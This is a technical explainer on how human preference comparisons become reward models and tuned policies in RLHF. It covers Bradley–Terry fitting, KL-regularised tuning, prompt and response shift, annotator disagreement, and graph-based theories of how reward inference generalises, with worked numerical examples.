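# Reward generalisation in RLHF: how preference information passes from annotators to tuned models, and where it transfers poorly

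## The stages of RLHF: from human comparisons to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to give any prompt and answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The method suits goals that people recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a good summary or a helpful tone. Annotators don't see most of the answers that the finished model gives, so its behaviour depends on reward generalisation, meaning how well scores learned from a limited set of judgements carry over to other prompts and answers.

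Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the game's own score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, with a reward model built on top of the language model itself.

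The recipe that became standard came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method, apart from small changes in data collection. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now combine RLHF with other techniques, notably reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. RLHF remains the main tool for tasks that can't be checked this way.

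### From prompts to comparisons

The pipeline starts from a model that can already follow instructions, because a raw pretrained model only continues text. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B receives the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, supplies the right name, and then runs on into fragments about executive orders and calendar systems. To produce a model that follows instructions, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. The reward model is later built from this fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference model that tuning keeps the final model close to.

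Next, developers choose prompts. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website, with a cap of 200 per user, and contractors wrote others. More than 96% of the data was in English, and open-ended writing tasks made up nearly half of the customer prompts used for the reward model. These choices matter because the reward model gets direct evidence only about the kinds of prompt in this set.

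The instruction-tuned model then generates several responses to each prompt, and annotators say which they prefer. A comparison, also called a preference pair, consists of one prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors saved time by ranking four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers as alternative sources of labels. Zhao also points out that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn from the labels. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the data contain little information about finer distinctions such as subtle untruths.

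### Fitting the reward model

Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how preferences arise. RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

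Here σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking either one. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the annotator picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance.

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the instruction-tuned model, removed its final layer, which predicts words, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Training minimises the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

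loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores one response 1 point above another, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator preferred the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the annotator preferred the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. People make mistakes even when one option is far better, but under the uncorrected formula such mistakes would almost never happen.

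The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores, called a prompt offset, doesn't change it. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

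Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. In a cross-validation experiment on InstructGPT's data, reward models reached 72.4% accuracy for annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% for other annotators. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on familiar kinds of prompts and responses, the reward models predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator's choice would have.

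### Tuning the policy

The language model being trained, called the policy, begins as a copy of the reference model. For each prompt, the policy generates a complete response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's policy trained on 31,000 prompts at this stage, without human labels.

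The policy does not pursue the score alone. The objective, for a policy π and a reference model π_ref, is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's responses. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement, so a smaller β allows more optimisation.

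The KL penalty guards against a faulty reward and also keeps the model's responses varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, even with a perfect reward model, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Such a policy would give the same answer every time, which is rarely what anyone wants from a language model.

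With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

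The proof starts by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves, for one prompt, J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions match, so J is highest at π = π_opt. A prompt offset cancels here too, because it multiplies the numerator of the formula for π_opt and Z(x) by the same factor.

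Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference model gives A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.8 while B's becomes 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so B's share rises to about 40%. The objective then equals roughly 0.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged would give 0.20, and always answering B would give −0.61, because the penalty for so large a move exceeds the reward. Other values of β give very different policies from the same scores:

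| β | Probability of B after tuning | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

An error of size e in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.3 changes the odds about twentyfold.

Training only approximates this solution, since nobody can list every response to a prompt. Developers usually rely on sampling and many small updates, for which Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. Direct preference optimisation, also simpler than PPO, uses the formula above to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

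### Why the reward has to generalise

InstructGPT's comparisons covered about 33,000 training prompts with at most nine responses each, or fewer than 300,000 responses in total. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber any dataset that annotators could produce. More labels can improve the reward model, but its scores for almost all possible responses will always be extrapolations.

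What matters is how far the extrapolation has to reach. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two ingredients. The labelled data combine one distribution of prompts with the responses of whichever earlier models wrote them. Tuning combines a possibly different distribution of prompts with the responses of the current policy. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, give the two mismatches the names that later sections use:

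- **Prompt shift** is a difference between the prompts on which annotators made comparisons and those on which the reward is used. It arises, for example, when a reward model trained on one subject area scores answers in another.
- **Response shift** is a difference between the responses that annotators compared and those that the reward model has to score, for the same prompts. It arises when another model writes the responses, or when the policy changes during training.

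Developers can reduce prompt shift by drawing both sets of prompts from the same source. Response shift is harder to avoid, because tuning is meant to change the policy's responses. In the two-response example, a response that made up a fifth of the reference model's output can become nearly all of the policy's. InstructGPT also had this mismatch, because most of its comparisons involved responses from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy and refit the reward model, but the next round of tuning changes the policy's responses again.

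In an early experiment, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of shifts in prompts and responses separately by machine-translating parts of a summarisation test into French, Spanish and German. The reward model's pairwise accuracy was 72.3% in English. It fell to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated and to 65.7% when only the responses were. Translation is a crude stand-in for what tuning does to a policy, and the experiment covered a single reward model on a single task, so the result is better evidence of which shift is worse than of how large the loss would be in practice.

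It is also hard to see the reward going wrong during tuning, because the true target is in people's heads. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The score that an experiment treats as the true target is called the gold reward, and the learned score that stands in for it during tuning is the proxy reward. As optimisation against the proxy continued, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

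How much a reward model can infer also depends on how its training comparisons are connected. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use the term information topology for the layout of the paths that preference information takes. On the large scale, these paths run from annotators to the reward model and then to the policy, which they describe as encoding followed by decoding. On the small scale, the paths link comparisons that have something in common, such as a shared response. Ouyang and colleagues saw the small-scale effect when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several closely related pairs. Training on all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem.

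Each stage of the large-scale path can lose or add information. Labelling reduces an annotator's opinion of two responses to a single choice, which also reflects fatigue, the wording of the instructions and personal taste. Fitting turns those choices into a score for every possible response, using the base model's existing knowledge to fill gaps in the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) counts this step among the basic approximations of RLHF. Tuning magnifies differences in score, including mistaken ones, and blends their effects with the reference model's existing tendencies.

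## What a comparison records about an annotator's preferences, and what it loses

An annotator may prefer one response because it is slightly clearer, or because the other contains a dangerous mistake. The training data records both preferences the same way, as a label naming the preferred response. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, and *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this limit to work out how many comparisons a learner needs. Real labels carry less because annotators make mistakes and want different things from a response.

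### The information in one label

A rough estimate treats the annotator as a symmetric noisy channel. One response is better, each of the two is equally likely to be that one, and the annotator picks it with probability p. The label then supplies

I = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about which response is better. H(p) measures the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. For an annotator who is right 75% of the time, H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.81, so the label carries about 0.19 bits. Two annotators who err independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would correspond to 84% reliability and about 0.36 bits per label.

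The calculation makes idealised assumptions about annotation: every pair has a right answer, all pairs are equally hard, and errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. If annotators share a preference for long answers, the assumptions about errors fail, and more labels from the same people won't average those errors out.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) drops the assumption that all comparisons are equally difficult. It models the log-odds of choosing one response over another as d + a·Δ, where Δ is the reward gap the annotator would see after careful study, a is the attention the comparison gets, and d is a default leaning, for example towards a familiar format. When a is close to zero and d is zero, the choice is nearly a coin toss even when Δ is large. The information a label carries about Δ shrinks with the square of a, so at half the attention it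 takes about four times as many labels to learn the same amount. A Bradley–Terry fit recovers only the product a·Δ, so it assigns the same small gap to two equally good answers and to a pair in which one answer contains a well-hidden error.

Xing also measured how much information labels contain in an experiment where the true gap between the options was known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single label carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, since people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

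### Strength of preference

Bradley–Terry fitting infers how much better one response is than another from how often annotators choose each, so it relies on annotators being less consistent when the gap is small. Annotators who never erred would pick the better response every time, however small the gap, so their labels would give the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them.

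*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two corrections, one of an obvious spelling error and one of dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers each corrected version, so the fitted gaps are equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only such rankings can always find the best model among those that training could produce. The best model may fix the medical answer at the expense of style elsewhere, and the rankings don't show whether that trade is worthwhile. Prompt offsets don't contribute to this problem, because they add the same amount to every model's total.

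Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary label. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This shows the amounts contain a consistent signal, though the payments were hypothetical. The method also assumes that a dollar has the same value at every level of spending.

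### How often annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which each pair of responses had several labels. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference. The researchers then sampled these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differing tastes or ambiguous prompts.

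Disagreement between annotators has little effect on the scores of reward models trained in the usual way. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated ratings from 1 to 5 scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points.

The recorded preference also depends on who the annotators are. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. To avoid having to resolve split votes, Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a separate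 label, and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%. Over the whole dataset, the share of items with opposite preferences ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for resolving split votes.

Yet the experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. Averaging over thousands of items cancelled most of the differences, and the models' win rates were mostly far enough apart that the rest didn't change the order. Jha had no ten-model dataset, but calculated that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, switching annotators would change at least one position with probability 0.86, compared with 0.28 for six models. The calculation assumes that the shifts in different models' win rates are independent and roughly normal. In any case, a stable ranking is little reassurance about reward models, because they learn from individual labels.

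### What a split vote can mean

If half the annotators choose each response, the reward model learns that the two are equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that three different situations produce an even split, and that anonymous two-way votes cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. Asking the same person twice and letting people decline to choose provide data that can.

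| Situation behind a 50–50 vote | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Annotators decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps hold firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie and guesses when forced | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Wavering is noise that developers can average out, firm disagreement between groups may justify giving different users different answers, and ties suggest that a model can learn little from the pair. In the model that Saravanan and colleagues use, the gap between the first two percentages is exactly half the variance in people's lasting preferences. They checked their results only on synthetic data, and real annotators may remember their first answer when asked again.

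### Averaging over differences the reward model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the labelling instructions. Because the reward model has to give each response a single score, fitting it combines the effects of all hidden contexts into that score.

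Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A by 1 unit and 40% prefer response B by 10 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. If every annotator picks the response they prefer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, in favour of A. If tuning then uses β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the best policy chooses A about 98% of the time.

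The outcome changes if each annotator instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Members of the majority then choose A only 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, while the minority almost always choose B. A's share falls to about 44%, and the fitted gap becomes 0.25 in favour of B. The order is now right because noisy choices preserve some information about preference strength, but the gap is still far below 3.4.

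With more than two responses, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another response from the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. The Borda order matches the order by mean utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. The two orders can differ when a minority cares far more about some responses than the majority does.

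The Borda count can also go wrong when every pairwise majority is right. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three responses, B the second best and C the worst. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, perhaps because C's faults are easiest to see next to B. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%, so the reward model ranks B first. No set of scores fits these three rates exactly. Xing found a similar inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. It was larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but it increased the loss of the best-fitting scores by only 0.0034 bits per comparison.

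The result can even depend on which other responses the developers sampled. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with two equally large groups of users and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first, even though nobody's preferences change. The effect persists with unlimited data. They derive this for direct preference optimisation and note that similar reasoning applies to RLHF with a separate reward model.

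### Why pairs cannot reveal types of annotator

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that groups of annotators with different preferences cannot, in general, be inferred from the data when each annotator labels a single pair. The proof uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half. If one half chooses the first response in a pair with probability q, the other half chooses it with probability 1 − q, so the overall probability is always 50%. A population with no preferences would produce the same data.

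Asking people to choose the best of three responses can separate these populations. Suppose half the people score the responses at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half score them at −3, 0 and 3. Every pairwise comparison still splits evenly, but when people choose among all three, the middle response wins only about 5% of the time and each of the others about 48%. People with no preferences would choose each response a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a result from econometrics to show that choices among three or more responses identify the whole distribution of preferences, even with one choice per person. The result requires that rewards be a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that the responses people see be unrelated to their preferences.

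Rankings of three or more responses also contain this information. InstructGPT's annotators produced such rankings, but splitting them into pairs and fitting one reward to all the pairs discards the information. Many varied pairs from each annotator would also provide it, though the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward.

The practical gain from three-way choices was modest in a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, in which each simulated user made one choice. For two groups with opposite personalities, models trained on pairwise choices had accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0%, and three-way choices raised both to 58.4%. Models trained with each user's true group known reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

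### Remedies, and the case for a single reward

The simplest remedy is to replace the majority's choice with a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each response. In the 60–40 case, training on the majority's choice keeps widening the reward gap in favour of A, while with a soft label of 0.6 the gap settles at 0.41. This prevents overconfidence, but the reward still favours A and doesn't show whether the population is divided or indifferent.

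A second approach gives each response a distribution of rewards, usually a normal distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which half the labels judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness, without giving the reward model information about which was which. They then tested pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its learned distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

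But comparisons alone don't determine these distributions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They add two labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its reward must have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

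In one test, the anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, against 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. It scored slightly lower on a second benchmark, PPE-P, with 58.2% against 59.3%. The threshold labels came from an AI judge, so they added that judge's output to the annotators' opinions. A normal distribution also describes two opposed camps poorly.

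Developers can instead model groups separately. Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between estimating each annotator's group and training one policy per group. They simulated users from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 answers per user. Accuracy was higher than with a single policy for Britain (71.0%, up from 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7%, up from 75.4%), but lower for Indonesia (by 1.7 points) and Mexico (by 0.7 points). Developers using this method have to choose how many groups to look for, and it is hard to assign a policy to a new user whose group is unknown. Testing the policies properly also requires personalised benchmarks.

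These difficulties are part of the case for a single reward. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. They argue that if one policy has to serve everyone, it should maximise the average reward across users. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group isn't well defined, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves every comparison the same but can change which group counts as worst off. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far each group falls short of what its own best policy would give it, and minimising the largest shortfall. This protects minorities better than averaging does. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that averaging can give too much influence to a few people with extreme preferences.

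Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to learn the average reward either, as the 60–40 case suggests. A second label from the same annotator allows a partial correction. They conclude that learning the average efficiently requires a separate reward model for each type of user, so even a developer who wants one policy needs to know which annotator gave each label.

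## How the layout of comparisons limits what a reward model can infer

If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, a reward model can infer that A is better than C even though nobody compared them. How far such inferences reach depends on which responses the comparisons connect. The most detailed theory of this for RLHF is by Qiu and colleagues, first released as *Rethinking Information Structures in RLHF* (2024). The theory has two parts, one on the whole pipeline and one on the dataset.

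### Encoding and decoding preferences

The pipeline theory treats RLHF as an autoencoder, a system that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Training the reward model encodes preferences, and training the policy decodes them. The pipeline works if the policy's behaviour matches the original preferences.

To define a match, Qiu and colleagues imagine an ideal human whose behaviour agrees perfectly with people's collective preferences. For a fixed prompt, this person gives response y with probability p_H(y), and the person's reward r_H satisfies

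p_H(y) = exp(β r_H(y)) / Σ exp(β r_H(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. An annotator who compares two responses reports a noisy estimate of log(p_H(y₁)/p_H(y₂)), so the better response is by definition the one the ideal human would be more likely to give.

Their convergence result, Theorem 3.1, has two conditions:

- As the dataset grows, the variance of any response's learned reward, given the learned reward of any other response, shrinks to zero, even for the worst pair.
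- Tuning finds the policy that exactly maximises E[r(y)] + β · H(π), where the entropy H(π) measures how varied the policy's responses are.

Under these conditions, as the number of comparisons grows, the reward model's gap between any two responses converges to the ideal human's gap, and the policy converges to p_H, the probabilities with which the ideal human gives each response. The proof first uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that the probability of a gap being off by more than ε is at most the gap's variance divided by ε². It then shows that, if the set of possible responses is finite, small errors in the reward cause only small errors in the policy's probabilities.

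The theorem uses β in two incompatible ways. The definition of p_H multiplies rewards by β, but the policy that maximises the entropy objective is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which divides them by β. Tuning therefore raises the ideal human's odds to the power 1/β², so the policy matches the ideal human only when β = 1. If the ideal human chooses one of two responses 60% of the time, a policy tuned with β = 0.5 would choose it 84% of the time. The proof in the appendix uses exp(r_H/β) for the ideal human's distribution, which removes the contradiction but requires the learned reward to be on the matching scale. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit recovers log p_H up to a constant, so tuning on it with β = 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, as in the earlier 60–40 case.

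Developers also normally use a KL penalty where the theorem has an entropy bonus, so the tuned policy still depends on the reference model. Even with a perfect reward and β = 1, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · p_H(y). If the ideal human gives response A 30% of the time and B 70%, and the reference model gives A 80% of the time, the tuned model gives A 63% of the time, and more comparisons won't change that. Qiu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 in their experiments.

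The first condition concerns variance, but a reward model with low variance can still be wrong. The proof assumes that the learned gap is correct on average, which it won't be if annotators share a bias. The theorem therefore applies to a pipeline with unbiased labels and exact tuning, where the only remaining source of error is uncertainty about the gaps. The dataset theory describes how quickly comparisons reduce that uncertainty.

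### Comparisons as a graph

Qiu and colleagues represent the evidence as a graph called an induced Bayesian network. Its nodes are all the possible responses to a prompt, and it has two kinds of edge:

- **Comparison edges** join responses that an annotator compared.
- **Inductive-bias edges** join responses whose rewards are related before anyone labels them, for example because they mean nearly the same thing. Formally, the two rewards must share more than a set amount of mutual information across the reward functions that the pretrained model could express.

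Each edge gives a probability distribution for one response's reward when the other's is known. The distribution is logistic, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. It is centred on the known reward for an inductive-bias edge, and on the known reward shifted by the gap the annotator reported for a comparison edge.

An inference path is a sequence of edges from one response to another. Its variance is the sum of the variances of its edges, and the inference distance between two responses is the smallest variance of any path between them. Qiu and colleagues judge a dataset by the mean inference distance between random pairs of responses, where lower is better.

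Suppose a prompt has five possible answers. A1, A2 and A3 are brief, and A1 resembles each of the other two. B1 and B2 are detailed and resemble each other. A logistic distribution with scale s has variance s²π²/3, so a comparison edge of scale 1 contributes 3.29. An inductive-bias edge of scale 0.5 contributes 0.82. An annotator compares A2 with B1 and judges B1 better by 2 points. The path from A1 to B2 then runs through A2 and B1, with variance

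0.82 + 3.29 + 0.82 = 4.93

The reward model would estimate that B2 is 2 points better than A1, with a standard deviation of 2.2. This gives a probability of slightly over 80% that B2 is better, although nobody has compared either answer with another.

Asking more people about the same pair helps only up to a point. With k labels, the variance of the comparison edge falls to roughly 3/k, so 30 labels would bring it to about 0.1. But the total can't fall below 1.64, because extra labels don't change the two inductive-bias edges. Comparing A3 with B2 instead creates a shorter path from A1 to B2, with variance 0.82 + 3.29 = 4.11.

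Real annotators usually pick a winner without reporting a gap in points. A single win puts no upper limit on the gap, so without prior knowledge of the rewards, the gap's variance would be infinite. With many labels, it matters less whether annotators report the gap or only the winner. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that errors shrink at the same rate, apart from constant factors, whether people choose between items or give numerical scores. The result assumes that the true scores lie within a known range.

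The restriction to one prompt is harder to remove than Qiu and colleagues suggest. No comparison joins responses to different prompts, so only inductive-bias edges can carry evidence between prompts. A path between two answers to a new prompt may pass through a familiar prompt. The sum of variances along that path counts the unknown offset between the prompts twice, although the offset cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. A theory of many prompts would have to describe how similar the reward gaps between responses are from one prompt to the next, which edges between single responses don't capture.

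### One path or all of them

Inference distance uses only the best path and ignores the others, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. In the example, once annotators have compared both A2 with B1 and A3 with B2, two separate paths connect A1 and B2. If each estimate counts in inverse proportion to its variance, the combined variance is

1 / (1/4.93 + 1/4.11) = 2.24

or little more than half that of the best path alone. The arithmetic is the same as for electrical resistors, where resistances in series add up and parallel routes lower the total. The variance from all paths together corresponds to the effective resistance between the two responses.

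Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that resistance is the right quantity when annotators compare each chosen pair many times. The relative error of the best method grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and they prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for individual pairs on a much wider range of graphs. For m items whose true rewards lie within a fixed range, the error in the estimated gap between two of them is at most of order

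√(R log m) + (log m)² / λ₂

R is the effective resistance between the two items. The spectral gap λ₂ measures how well connected the whole graph is, and is small when only a few comparisons join two large groups. The bound applies when λ₂ grows faster than (log m)². It holds even when some items appear in far more comparisons than others, a case that earlier results often excluded.

Counting all the paths between two responses instead of only the best one can greatly reduce the estimated uncertainty. If annotators compare every pair among 100 responses once, the best path between any two has variance 3.29, but the effective resistance, which accounts for all paths, is only 0.066. Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected graph with at most one comparison per pair, the resistance between two items is close to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of comparisons involving each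 item and each comparison counts as one unit of resistance. Because inference distance uses only the best path, it is a reasonable guide for sparse data but overstates the uncertainty in dense data.

These classical results cover only items that someone has compared. A new response has no comparison edges, so its score would be undetermined. Qiu and colleagues add the inductive-bias edges, and without something like them no theory could explain how a reward model scores new text.

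### Independent responses and trees of responses

Qiu and colleagues use the graph to compare two ways of generating responses for annotation. In a chain-based dataset, which is the usual kind, the model writes every response independently. In a tree-based dataset, responses share their openings. The procedure for building a tree is:

1. Place the prompt at the root.
2. Choose a node that is above the full depth and has fewer than B branches, and join the text on the path from the root to that node.
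3. Have the model complete this text into a full response, then split the new part into segments that form a path down to the full depth.
4. Repeat until every node above the bottom has B branches.

Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response. Annotators compare randomly chosen pairs of these responses. The analysis simplifies the tree to B subtrees with B leaves each. It treats leaves in the same subtree as close together and leaves in different subtrees as unrelated.

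The results depend on which responses the model treats as similar. Qiu and colleagues summarise this with a structural function, F(M). They divide all responses into M clusters of similar size, keeping the members of each cluster as close together as possible. F(M) is the average inference distance within these clusters when paths use only inductive-bias edges. F(1), written I, is the average distance over the whole set.

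If the responses form a long line in which each resembles only its neighbours, cutting the line into M pieces gives F(M) ≈ I/M. If every response resembles one central response, F stays roughly constant however many pieces the set is divided into. Qiu and colleagues call a task highly diverse when F(M) falls as a power of M, I · M^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

In a chain-based dataset, n comparisons form random links between the M clusters. A typical route takes about log M / log(n/M) hops, and each hop adds one comparison plus the distance F(M) across a cluster. Finer clusters are shorter to cross, but the route takes more hops. In a tree-based dataset, the leaves of each subtree are already close together, so crossing a subtree adds little distance. The larger distances come only at the ends of the route, from the first response to a subtree and from a subtree to the last response.

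The table gives the resulting bounds on mean inference distance, up to constant factors. Variance is "large" when the inductive-bias part of the path is at least as uncertain as a comparison, and "small" when that part's uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

| How F(M) falls | Variance | Chain-based data | Tree-based data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As I · M^(−α) | Large | I (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α log log n) | I (log n)^(2α) / n^α |
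| As I · M^(−α) | Small | I^(2/(2+α)) / n^(α/(2+α)) | I^(2/(2+α)) (log n)^(2α/(2+α)) / n^(α/(2+α)) |
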